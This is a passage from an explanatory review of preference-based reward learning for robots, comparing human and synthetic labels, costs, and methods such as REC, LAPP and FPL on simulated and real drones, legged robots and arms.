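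As in the 2017 experiments, a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the original. When Hu and colleagues supplied synthetic comparisons throughout training, their method often learned faster than an algorithm using the hidden reward, and it scored higher on four-legged running. They suggest that the learned reward contained more information about an action's longer-term effects. This could help a project that already has a good reward formula train on it more effectively.

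### People compared with synthetic labellers

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels from people lead to the same results as labels from a program in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run with each kind of label. Each policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, collected in ten rounds. For the human labels, fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part.

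The researchers scored every policy with the benchmark reward that had produced the synthetic labels. In the table, a score of 1 means a policy did as well as one trained directly on that reward.

| Period of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last round of labels | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Until the last round of labels | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
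| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of labels worked almost equally well until labelling ended. After that, the policies trained on synthetic labels performed better, especially at standing.

In a separate test of the first round, people and the synthetic labeller judged the same clips of mostly aimless movement. Human labels led to better policies on all three tasks. For walking, the score was 0.87 with human labels and 0.69 with synthetic ones. The two sets of labels matched on only 58% to 75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people helped by declaring ties. The synthetic labeller always picked a winner, even when neither clip showed anything like walking.

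They attribute the later gap to people's difficulty in choosing between clips that both look nearly right. This is plausible, but agreement among the labellers rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If the choices had simply become harder, agreement would probably have fallen. People may instead have agreed on a way of standing or walking that the formula doesn't reward as highly. The study can't separate these explanations, because it used the formula to score the policies and nobody rated the finished robots.

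Human labels didn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In the published example of the "walking" policy, both the robot's feet leave the ground at the same time, so it is running.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are reasonable for developing algorithms, but results from the end of training may not carry over to people. This is a serious limitation for a real robot, because people will use the policy it has at the end of training.

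### Human labels for a running robot

Hu and colleagues ran a small test with a reward formula that was clearly incomplete. The formula rewards the Cheetah, a simulated running robot, only for forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. They trained one policy on comparisons that a program computed from this formula, and another on 100 comparisons made by two people on the team, who could skip pairs they found too hard to judge.

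The policy trained on human labels ran more naturally, while the one trained on the program's labels moved more aggressively and sometimes rolled over. One pair of clips shows why. In the first clip the robot stands still, and in the second it lies back but slides forward a little. The program ranks the second clip higher because it measures only forward movement, but a person who wants the robot to run would be unlikely to choose it.

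This kind of improvement wouldn't show up in a score on the original reward, and it took only 100 answers. However, the researchers who gave the labels also judged the result, and they report no independent ratings. The formula was also easy to beat. The walking rewards in the same set of benchmarks include a term for keeping the body upright, and adding a similar term to the Cheetah's reward might have prevented the rolling. The test shows that human labels can correct a careless formula, but it doesn't compare them with the formula an engineer would write after watching the robot roll over.

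### What the labels would cost on hardware

Suppose a person needs 15 seconds to watch and compare two clips, and a physical robot needs 40 seconds to produce each clip, including resetting the scene. If every comparison uses two new clips, 1,000 comparisons take 4.2 hours of the person's time and 22 hours of the robot's.

| Comparisons | Person's time | Robot's time | Simulated task with this budget |
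|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 minutes | 2.2 hours | Cheetah running |
| 1,000 | 4.2 hours | 22 hours | Four-legged running |
| 3,000 | 12.5 hours | 67 hours | Opening a drawer |
| 10,000 | 42 hours | 222 hours | Humanoid standing up |

Labelling therefore takes less time than running the robot. Someone may also have to stay with the robot for much of the 22 hours to reset objects and stop it when something goes wrong.

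The robot could need less time than this, because a long attempt can supply several clips and each clip can appear in more than one comparison. Some of the time also isn't extra, since the robot has to practise anyway. But in HIL-SERL, robot arms learned their tasks in one to six hours of practice with a success classifier, demonstrations and corrections. A preference-based method that needed 22 hours would have to produce a noticeably better robot to justify the extra time.

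Early movements are another problem, because an untrained policy moves almost at random and can strip gears, break objects or injure someone. PEBBLE starts with a practice phase that steers the robot into unfamiliar situations, which for a real arm include pushing against the table and reaching its joint limits. This phase lasted 9,000 steps in Hu and colleagues' experiments. At ten steps per second, it would take a real arm 15 minutes, before anyone had expressed a preference. Engineers can limit the arm's speed and force, but this also limits what the clips can show.

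Labellers have to keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes, so a project can't collect all their judgements at the start. The robot may have to wait for each new round of judgements.

### Ways to lower the cost

One way to reduce the number of comparisons needed is to choose the most useful ones. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the reward model's uncertainty and pick the pair of clips whose comparison should reduce it most. A neural network has too many adjustable numbers to calculate this uncertainty exactly, so their method tracks it in a much smaller set of numbers that controls the whole network. The method needed no more comparisons than the rival methods and ran much faster. These tests also used simulated benchmarks, and choosing better questions doesn't by itself make the first clips safer to record.

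A reward model can also start with knowledge from earlier tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Donald Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, 2022) pretrains the model on other tasks and then adapts it to a new one. A model trained on doors and drawers, for instance, might need few new comparisons to learn about windows. This depends on having suitable earlier data. Cao and colleagues object that methods for reducing the number of comparisons often assume that past feedback can be reused, or can't guide the robot directly towards the new task.

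Their own method, the Residual Reward Model, starts with a simple hand-written reward instead:

total reward = simple reward + learned correction

The network that learns the correction from comparisons takes the simple reward's value as an input and outputs a value between −1 and 1. The simple reward gives the robot something sensible to do from the start, so the method can skip PEBBLE's initial practice.

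Cao and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka Panda arm, which had to reach a target, push a cube, and pick up a cube and carry it to a target. For the two cube tasks, the simple reward was only the negative distance between the gripper and the cube. This rewarded the arm for approaching the cube but included nothing about where the cube should go, so that information had to come from the comparisons.

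The policies were trained in simulation and then run on the real arm without further training. A synthetic labeller used a formula for the complete task to provide 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. The table gives the number of comparisons this schedule implies and the policies' success on the real arm.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Residual Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 500 | 33% | 45% |
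| Reach | 1,500 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 6,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push | 8,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up and carry | 6,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up and carry | 8,000 | 0% | 95% |

The simple reward made a large difference on the hardest task and a small one on the others by the end of training. Cao and colleagues report 100 trials per figure, but 100 trials can't produce their result of 33.3%, so some figures may come from fewer trials. The experiment shows that policies trained on comparisons can work on a physical arm, but not that people could have supplied the comparisons, since 6,000 answers at 15 seconds each would take 25 hours.

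Cao and colleagues used human labels only in a separate simulated window-opening task. Five volunteers answered the queries, with a budget of 400 comparisons, and the Residual Reward Model learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the video as a rough guide. The volunteers didn't have to follow it, but their answers weren't independent of the reward formula.

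The Residual Reward Model was also more robust to wrong answers, which matters because people make mistakes. When the researchers made 10% of the synthetic answers wrong in a simulated button-pressing task, a method that relied on comparisons alone succeeded 16% of the time, while a Residual Reward Model with a simple distance reward succeeded 99%. With 15% wrong answers, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%.

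Training in simulation also removes most of the 22 hours of robot time from the illustrative budget, because people can compare simulated clips and the real robot only has to run the finished policy. But this works best for tasks that a simulator models well, which are also the tasks where an engineer can most easily write a reward formula. Cao and colleagues already had a formula for the Franka arm and used it to generate the labels.

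## Style in flight and walking

When a task is easy to simulate, a reward formula for it is usually easy to write too, but style may be an exception. Simulators model flying drones and walking robots well enough for a policy trained in simulation to work on the real machine. But a formula that keeps a drone flying or a robot upright may leave out what people like about the way it moves. Style in flight and walking should therefore be among the tasks where preference-based rewards are most likely to beat hand-engineered ones.

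### A drone that flies loops

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a quadrotor drone to fly consecutive vertical loops. The policy receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, and the policy's last command. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. Training takes place entirely in simulation.

The researchers also wrote a shaped reward for the loop:

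reward = 0.5 × (speed around the circle) − 3 × (distance from the circle's plane) − (penalty for jerky commands)

Speed above a set limit earns nothing extra, and the penalty protects the hardware. Suppose the drone circles 10 centimetres outside the plane at 4 metres per second, which is below the limit, and its commands are smooth. It earns 0.5 × 4 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7 per step. Returning to the plane would add 0.3, as much as flying 0.6 metres per second faster. The formula is much shorter than the ten-term reward for the Go2, and none of its terms directly measures the loop's size, its roundness or how evenly the drone flies through it.

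Merk and colleagues call their preference-based method REC, short for Reward Ensemble under Confidence. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty.

1. Five small neural networks each estimate the reward for every moment of a clip, which lasts 1.25 seconds.
2. For each moment, the software calculates the mean of the five estimates and their standard deviation, which shows how much the networks disagree.
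3. It adds up the means to get the clip's total, M. It squares the standard deviations, adds them up and takes the square root to get the clip's uncertainty, S.
4. It calculates the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((M1 − M2) / √(S1² + S2²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Suppose the two clips have totals of 2.0 and 1.0. If S is 0.5 for both, the probability is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. If S is 2 for both, it is Φ(0.35), or 0.64. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.73 in both cases because it does not include the disagreement.

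An extra term in the loss keeps the average disagreement near a target value. Without it, the five networks could converge on identical estimates, and the method would lose its measure of uncertainty. REC also adds a random bonus to the policy's reward, and this bonus tends to be larger where the networks disagree more. It encourages the drone to try manoeuvres that the labels so far provide little evidence about. Before each round of fitting, the software resets the network that predicted the newest answers worst.

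### The 88.4% score

Merk and colleagues first tested REC with 1,000 synthetic labels. The table gives each method's best score on the shaped reward, averaged over three training runs.

| Source of the reward | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 432 | 191 |
| Comparisons, standard method | 239 | 157 |
| Comparisons, with uncertainty in the fit | 281 | 187 |
| Comparisons, with uncertainty and the bonus | 154 | 174 |
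| Comparisons, with uncertainty, bonus and resets (REC) | 382 | 81 |

REC reached 88.4% of the shaped reward's score, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. But the shaped reward also supplied the synthetic labels, so the 88.4% measures how well REC recovered that reward, not whether preference comparisons can improve on it.

The figure is also uncertain. With three runs and a standard deviation of 191, the standard error of the shaped reward's average is about 110, more than twice the gap between the shaped reward and REC. In the first version of their paper, Merk and colleagues say high variance kept them from showing statistical significance across all conditions. Drones in training often failed to get past the first half-flip, so the average of 432 probably combines good runs with poor ones and is a weak estimate of the best loop the formula can produce.

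It is also unclear which parts of REC help. In the 2026 revision, Merk and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the new fit and the exploration bonus. On the drone, however, the score fell from 281 to 154 when they added the bonus, and rose only when they added the resets. On a simulated two-legged walker, the bonus helped and the resets slightly lowered the score. The full version of REC scored 815 there, against 931 for the benchmark's own reward.

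### The 60.7% agreement

For the second test, one person replaced the synthetic labeller. This person viewed 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and couldn't judge 64 of them, which left 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair. Merk and colleagues then checked how often the person's choice matched the shaped reward.

| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
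|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Shaped reward higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the person and the formula agreed on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected from random choices. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities observers care about, such as smoothness and timing, and that the low agreement doesn't mean the person labelled badly.

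That may be true, but the number isn't enough to show it. The formula penalises jerky commands, which the person couldn't see. Merk and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a loop can look better from one camera angle than from another. When the person and the formula disagreed, the person may have noticed something missing from the formula, or the formula may have included something the person couldn't see.

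Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality. Early in training, both clips often show a failed half-flip, and the shaped reward always ranks one higher, however small the difference. The drone's 60.7% agreement falls within the 58% to 75% that Metcalf and colleagues found for early clips of standing, walking and running, which involve little artistry.

The table also shows that the person chose the first clip in 519 of the 924 pairs (56%). This would be very unlikely if the clips were in random order and the person did not favour the first one. The software may have tended to put newer, better clips first, which would explain some of the difference. Repeating some pairs in reverse order would have tested whether the person favoured the first clip, and a second labeller would have shown how much two people agree. Merk and colleagues recommend several labellers for future work.

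Chen and colleagues obtained a similar figure with MAPL. When they asked a language model for one overall judgement on each pair of simulated walks, its answers matched an expert's reward on 63% of the pairs. They treated the mismatches as the labeller's errors, whereas Merk and colleagues treated theirs as the formula's errors. An agreement rate alone can't show which interpretation is right, because it measures only how often two sets of judgements match. Finding out which set produces better flying requires comparing the resulting flights.

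### Flights on the real drone

Merk and colleagues ran four policies on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training on it. One had learned from the shaped reward, one from synthetic labels with the standard method, one from synthetic labels with REC, and one from the person's labels with REC. For the first three, the researchers used the version that scored highest in simulation. The labeller chose which version of the fourth to use.

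All four flew continuous loops on hardware, even the policy from the standard method, which averaged 55.2% in simulation. The flights show that both a person's comparisons and the shaped reward can teach a real drone a difficult manoeuvre.

The results don't show which loop is better. The paper includes long-exposure photographs of the four flights, but no independent viewers rated them. The 2017 backflip comparison also lacked independent ratings, which would have been easy to collect here. The researchers could have filmed each policy from several angles and asked people to compare the films without knowing which reward produced each one. They could also have reported energy use and tracking errors to show whether a more attractive loop put more strain on the drone.

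A second manoeuvre is better evidence for comparisons. Merk and colleagues taught the drone the shape of a vertical figure-8, which they also call a double powerloop, using only a person's comparisons. They did not change any of REC's settings, and they used no formula to supply the labels, guide the policy or score the result. The policy flew the manoeuvre on the real drone.

Still, the demonstration doesn't show that a formula would have been hard to write, because nobody tried to write one. An engineer could probably adapt the loop's reward by using two circles, one above the other, with the drone flying them in opposite directions. The drone's height would determine which circle applied. That might take less time than labelling 1,000 pairs. The labelling also took some preparation specific to the manoeuvre. Merk and colleagues point out that setting up a useful camera view already requires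 some idea of what the final flight should look like.

Merk and colleagues suggest that this approach would let non-experts specify new stunts. That is plausible, but to test it, several non-experts would each need to imagine a different stunt and judge whether the drone performed it.

### Happy, sad and nervous walks

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) needed only four ranked behaviours for each style of walking, because the ranking had to determine only five numbers. These are the robot's speed, its pitch (how far the front of the body tilts up or down) and three numbers that stand for gaits. The gaits are the trot; the pace, in which the two legs on the same side move together; and the bound, in which the front legs move together and then the hind legs.

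The robot uses the gait with the highest number. The researchers built a reward term for each of the five numbers, such as one based on the squared difference between the actual pitch and the target pitch. During training in simulation, the five numbers vary at random, and the policy receives them as input. The finished policy can therefore switch to a new style immediately when someone changes the numbers.

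The method finds the numbers for a particular style in four steps.

1. A person describes the style in words, such as "playful".
2. GPT-4 proposes candidate sets of five numbers, guided by an expert's examples of other gaits.
3. The robot performs the candidates, and the person ranks them.
4. The software uses the Bradley-Terry formula to find the five numbers that best explain the ranking.

There are 24 ways to rank four behaviours, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, which is very little for choosing a speed, a pitch and a gait. To get more training data, the software cuts the recordings into short overlapping segments and assumes that the person's ranking holds for all of them. With 100-step recordings and 50-step segments, the six pairs in a ranking become 15,000. But the extra pairs contain no new information about the person's taste, so the result depends heavily on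 the quality of the behaviours being ranked.

Clark and colleagues tested this in simulation with five styles: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. An expert chose the five correct numbers for each style, and a synthetic labeller used them to rank the candidates. The average squared error was 0.223 for rankings of GPT-4's candidates, 0.455 for rankings of random candidates and 0.821 for GPT-4 alone.

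In two small studies, people then rated how well the walks matched the intended style on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, 11 participants watched videos of the five styles. These walks came from the earlier test, so no participant's ranking had influenced them. In the second, 5 participants each described two styles of their own and ranked four candidates.

| Method | 11 participants, preset styles | 5 participants, own styles |
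|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, revised after comments from the participant | not tested | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 ranking its own candidates | 3.90 | not tested |
| Ranking random candidates | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Ranking GPT-4's candidates | 5.46 | 5.5 |

In both studies, participants preferred the combined method to its rivals about 76% of the time. Plain preference learning, with random candidates, scored only 0.1 points higher than GPT-4 alone, well within the uncertainty of the ratings. This suggests that a few comparisons help refine a good first guess but are nearly useless without one. Verbal comments improved GPT-4's guess only a little, so the rankings contained information that participants found hard to describe.

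The researchers in the second study also ran their policies on a real robot, the Pupper v3. The study lasted about 20 minutes, a much smaller burden than 1,000 drone clips, but much of the work had already gone into the five reward terms. The rankings could only choose settings for those terms. If "nervous" requires a sudden stop or a glance over the shoulder, no setting of speed, pitch and gait will produce it. Clark and colleagues list chains of behaviours as future work and warn that using more than five numbers might require more rankings.

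The studies also didn't test the obvious alternative of letting the person set the five numbers directly, with two sliders and three buttons. Clark and colleagues observe that most people don't know the difference between a pace and a trot, but someone who presses each button and watches the robot can see the difference without knowing the names. Without that test, we can conclude from the 76% that ranking beats the other automatic ways of choosing the numbers, but not that people need to rank behaviours at all.

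### Judgements from language models

*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini instead of a person to compare clips. The model receives measurements from two clips, such as body speed, tilt and foot contacts, along with a written description of the wanted behaviour, and picks the better clip. A full training run costs about three dollars in model fees.

LAPP doesn't replace the hand-engineered reward:

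total reward = hand-engineered reward + β × learned reward

The weight β is 1 for every task except a backflip, where it is 50 because some terms of the hand-engineered reward are very large. Expert researchers wrote the hand-engineered reward formulas, so LAPP tests whether a language model's comparisons can improve a robot that already has a good formula.

In simulation, preference-based rewards gave the Unitree Go2 a style that its hand-engineered reward didn't specify. The robot took 4.54 steps per second with instructions for quick steps and 1.67 with instructions for slow steps. Reward code from Eureka had a weaker effect, producing 3.06 steps per second for quick and 2.38 for slow. The hand-engineered reward alone produced 2.78, but it had no term for step frequency. A fairer comparison would include one, since a simulator can count foot contacts exactly.

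The simulated Go2 also learned a full backflip with LAPP, but rotated only 49 degrees with the hand-engineered reward and 53 with Eureka's. All three versions had help in training, including jumping practice, mid-air starts and a lighter robot. A method cited by Jian and colleagues did achieve the backflip with hand-engineered rewards, by dividing the movement into five stages with a reward for each, although they describe the backflip as impossible with manual rewards. LAPP's result is therefore better evidence that its approach saves labour than that hand-engineered rewards can't produce a backflip.

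The researchers tested trotting, bounding and climbing stairs 17 centimetres high on a real Go2, but report the backflip only in simulation. The robot trained with LAPP went up and down the stairs. Robots trained for the same time with the hand-engineered reward or Eureka's often stumbled and fell. All these policies came from round 2,200 of a training run that normally lasts 5,000. The test shows that LAPP learned faster, but the other policies might have caught up with more training. The paper doesn't report how many times each robot tried the stairs.

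Chen and colleagues, who ran MAPL only in simulation, also tested LAPP without the hand-engineered part of its reward, and it failed to learn a useful walk. This suggests that LAPP's comparisons can refine the behaviour a hand-engineered reward produces but don't contain enough information to replace that reward.

MAPL's separate questions drew more accurate answers from the language model (GPT-5-mini). These matched the corresponding parts of the expert's reward on 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness, compared with 68% for LAPP's single question about overall quality. MAPL also rewards improvement instead of the score itself:

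reward = score now − score one step earlier

The robot is rewarded for increases in the learned score, so it earns 0.3 when the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3 and nothing more if the score stays at 2.3. Training worked much worse without this change to the reward. But the tests measured how well the robot followed commands and held its body steady, so they don't show whether people would find its walk attractive.

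Neither study used human labels. A language model can apply an instruction such as "step quickly" to a table of foot contacts, which may save an engineer some work. But if viewers dislike something the instructions don't mention, the model's labels won't reflect that unless its preferences happen to match theirs.

Judging style is also hard when all the clips look alike, as they often do once a single policy has learned to walk. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares clips from different policies. A second network estimates whether a person could tell which of two clips is better. The training reward gives 60% of its weight to walking in a way that is easy to tell apart from earlier policies, and 40% to the learned preferences. Kadokawa and colleagues report that their method needs fewer comparisons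 than earlier ones, and they ran the resulting policies on a real legged robot. Chen and colleagues say DAPPER used a vision-language model to judge the clips, so its results may not show how well the method works with people.

### Copying a reference motion

If a robot is shaped like a person or an animal, a recording of a natural walk can replace human preference comparisons between the robot's attempts. In the simplest method, motion tracking, the reward function compares the robot's pose at each moment with the pose at the same moment in the recording, and the reward falls as the difference grows.

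Tracking ties the robot to the timing of one recording. Adversarial motion priors, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for animated characters in physics simulations, loosen this tie. A neural network called a discriminator looks at pairs of successive poses and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the robot. The robot earns a style reward based on this output, D:

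style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

Movement that the discriminator can't distinguish from the recordings gets D = 1 and receives a reward of 1. An uncertain output of D = 0 gives a reward of 0.75, and clearly artificial movement with D = −1 receives no reward. An engineer adds a reward for the task, such as walking at a given speed. The discriminator keeps training on the robot's new movements as the robot improves. This resembles preference-based learning in which every recording is automatically preferred to every attempt by the robot, so nobody has to label preferences.

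Later work gives users some control over the style. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) trains Unitree's G1 humanoid with a "preference-conditioned motion prior". Here a preference is a set of five weights for energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness, and no one compares clips during training. The weights add up to 1 and change at random between training episodes. The reward combines these five terms with a smaller one for following the commanded speed. A person who wants the robot to lift its feet higher can raise one weight, which is similar to using the sliders that were missing from the study of expressive walks.

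Rewarding a robot for tracking a reference motion can make it worse at recovering from disturbances. A humanoid pushed from the side may need to throw out an arm or take an awkward step, but a tracking reward penalises these movements because the recording shows a calm walk. *Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia et al., 2026) measured this effect on the G1 in simulation and hardware tests. The policy trained by motion imitation came closest to the reference style, but it failed to recover from disturbances about five times as often as a policy trained only on the task. The task-only policy recovered well but moved much less naturally. According to Nedelchev and colleagues, such policies often end up with stiff, asymmetric gaits.

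They solve this by making the reference depend on what the robot is doing. Before training, they build a model that takes the recent leg movement and the commanded speed, and predicts suitable upper-body positions and features of the gait. Training then rewards the robot for matching these predictions. After a push, the legs move differently, so the targets change too. Once trained, the robot runs without the predictor. The method reduced the error in upper-body style roughly tenfold compared with the policy trained only on the task, and the robot still recovered from disturbances as often.

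This error measures how closely the robot matches a style, not how much viewers like it. Even so, a preference-based reward for a natural humanoid walk should now be compared with this method, which has worked on a real humanoid, handles pushes and needs no labelling. Beating it would be a much stronger result than beating a stiff walk trained only on the task.

### When no reference exists

Reference motions are harder to find for bodies and movements without a natural counterpart, such as a quadrotor or a Go2's crab crawl. But even these movements don't always require preference comparisons. A skilled pilot could record a figure-8, an animator could draw a crawl, and a language model can generate a rough motion, as in *MimicAgent*. An engineer then has to check that the robot's motors and joints can perform the motion.

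Comparisons have a clearer advantage over recordings when style depends on how a robot responds to its surroundings. A recording can show a confident walk, but a robot in a corridor also has to slow down for a child, step aside for a trolley and recover when someone bumps into it. Recording a reference for every combination would take a long time, while a person could watch simulated encounters and say which response seems calmer. None of the studies of flight and walking described here tested this approach, which would also require a simulator with believable people.

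For ordinary walking, comparisons may be most useful after training. An engineer can produce six good walks with different references or weights, run them on the robot and ask the people who will share a building with it to choose between them. Clark and colleagues found that ranking helped far more when the candidates were already good, which supports this order of work. Comparing every pair of walks would take 15 comparisons, and the choices would also provide the blind test that the drone study lacks.

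## Quality of work in manipulation

When a robot arm puts toast on a plate, a camera can show whether the toast arrived. It is harder to measure whether the robot tore it, handled it hygienically or dropped it from a height. A success detector gives all these attempts the same reward. Simulators also help less than they do with flying or walking, because food and cloth are hard to simulate. There are therefore fewer alternatives to human judgements of quality in manipulation.

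Some aspects of manipulation quality can be measured without human judgements. *Shades of Success* (2026) lists measurements that researchers already add to a success test, such as completion time, path length, jerk, collisions and slips. It also proposes a score for geometric precision that needs no human quality labels. Human judgements are worth collecting only for what such measurements miss.

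Two studies from 2026 trained real robot arms using human judgements of quality. Torne and colleagues asked people to compare recordings, while *How to Peel with a Knife*, by Lin, Deng and colleagues, used one expert's ratings. Both studies report large improvements.

### Comparisons along named qualities

In one recording of the toast task, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. An annotator choosing the better attempt overall must decide whether hygiene matters more than plating. With Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), the method of Torne and colleagues, annotators judge each quality separately, so they can favour the spatula attempt for hygiene and the gripper attempt for plating.

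1. The project starts with recordings of the task that vary in quality and strategy.
2. An annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each quality, or marks them as equal. The software discards the ties.
3. A reward model learns to score an attempt on any quality named in words.
4. A policy learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour, good and bad, together with its scores.
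5. The robot tries the task with the new policy, people compare the new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives a question, such as "What is the score for hygiene?", and images from two cameras, sampled at intervals through the attempt. It scores each sampled moment in the light of everything before it, and the sum is the attempt's total for that quality. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula once per quality:

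P(1 preferred to 2 on quality k) = exp(R1k) / (exp(R1k) + exp(R2k))

R1k and R2k are the two attempts' totals for quality k. Suppose the gripper attempt scores 0 for hygiene and 2 for plating, while the spatula attempt scores 2 for hygiene and 0 for plating. The model then gives an 88% chance that the annotator prefers the spatula attempt for hygiene, and the same chance that they prefer the gripper attempt for plating. A single reward that added the two qualities would give both attempts a total of 2 and predict 50%, losing the information about what each attempt did well.

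The policy starts from π0.5, an openly available vision-language-action model. For each quality, the software subtracts the average over all recordings from each recording's score and divides by the standard deviation. If the average for speed is 12 and the standard deviation is 4, a recording that scores 18 gets (18 − 12) / 4 = 1.5. The software adds "speed: 1.5" to the written instruction, along with the scores for the other qualities. After training, the operator asks for high scores, and the policy produces behaviour like that in the high-scoring recordings.

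The policy imitates graded recordings, and the operator requests good grades, whereas preference-based reinforcement learning usually searches for the behaviour with the largest reward. The requested grades must stay within the range found in the recordings, and Torne and colleagues leave choosing them automatically to future work.

### Results on four real tasks

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a Franka arm with four tasks. The robot had to lay a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup; plate a piece of toast; fold a pair of shorts three times; and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator chose. They compared FPL with four alternatives, giving each method 20 attempts per task.

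| Method | Lay table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with the robot's successful attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

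FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, imitation with successful attempts added. The gap on toast, 14 successes against 6, is unlikely to be luck. The gap on the shorts, 11 against 6, could more easily be luck. The table-laying score must include partial credit, since 94% of 20 attempts isn't a whole number.

The cube task inflates the average difference. Torne and colleagues designed it to test whether an operator can steer a finished policy towards a chosen bowl. Policies without separate scores for the bowls could not be steered this way, so they succeeded about one time in three, as expected by chance. Without this task, FPL averages 73% and the next best method 40%, which is still a large gap.

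The rows for overall comparisons are the most informative, because these policies used scores the same way FPL did and differed only in the question people were asked. On the toast task, FPL learned from 295 pairs, which produced 1,477 judgements. The robot never succeeded when trained on 295 overall comparisons, and with 1,492 it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, no better than plain imitation.

More labelling time can't explain FPL's advantage here. Annotators gave separate judgements about 1.85 times as fast per label, because they watched each pair once and answered about five questions. At that rate, the 1,492 overall comparisons took nearly twice as long as FPL's 1,477 judgements. (On the shorts, Torne and colleagues stopped at 1,336 overall comparisons because matching FPL's number of labels would have cost too much, but they still spent more time on them than on FPL's labels.)

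The comparison with imitation is weaker because nobody spent as many hours recording extra demonstrations or correcting the robot during practice as the annotators spent giving preferences. The 38-point gap therefore doesn't measure the advantage of preferences for equal human effort.

FPL needed a modest amount of data from the robot. Each of the four tasks used 239 to 325 pairs and 128 to 400 robot attempts. For many tasks, a project could collect this much in days, partly because one recording can appear in several pairs.

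### How freely people chose the qualities

Annotators wrote their own criteria for the toast task, producing 41 different labels. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about many things, but they also sort the labels into only six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up more than 280 times in 295 pairs. Much of the variety is therefore in wording, such as "fast" and "speed". The policy used five qualities.

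The researchers defined the qualities in advance for table laying and the cube. They report in their appendix that they did the same for the shorts task, but elsewhere they write that the annotators came up with their own criteria. For most of the tasks, then, the evidence supports using a checklist written by people who know the job. It is less informative about the value of letting annotators write their own criteria.

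A checklist can still omit criteria that matter later in training. When judging the shorts folding, annotators first looked at whether the robot made each fold. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and final alignment. An engineer tuning a reward formula would make the same kind of change by adding terms.

Of the five qualities for toast, a program could compute speed from a clock and smoothness from the arm's joint readings. Human judgements are most valuable for hygiene, damage to the toast and plating, which are harder to compute. A project could ask people to judge those three and use formulas for speed and smoothness.

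### When overall comparisons are enough

FPL's success may come from using human preferences or from dividing those preferences into parts, and the simulated tests separate these two possibilities. In one task, the robot must put some bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. In another, it must place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg. The recordings for the peg task show fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. The score for this task is throughput, which rises with both success and speed.

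| Method | Rearranging objects (success) | Right-hand peg (throughput) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Advantage conditioning | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of labels | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| FPL's reward, averaged into one number | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| FPL | 0.84 | 1.19 |

Advantage conditioning, adapted from the method behind π\*0.6, learns from success labels and time. Few recordings of the rearranging task showed a complete success, so it had little to learn from. Overall comparisons could also rank the failures and raised success from 0.17 to 0.73. Dividing the judgements added little, since the difference between 0.79 and 0.84 is well within the uncertainty of three training runs.

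On the peg task, training on overall comparisons didn't help, with those policies scoring 0.67 against 0.71 for imitation. A more detailed table in the same paper gives imitation 0.63, which doesn't change the conclusion. With FPL, the operator could ask for the right-hand peg and high speed together, a combination that wasn't in any recording. The robot finished in 253 steps on average, compared with roughly 390 for the policies trained on overall comparisons.

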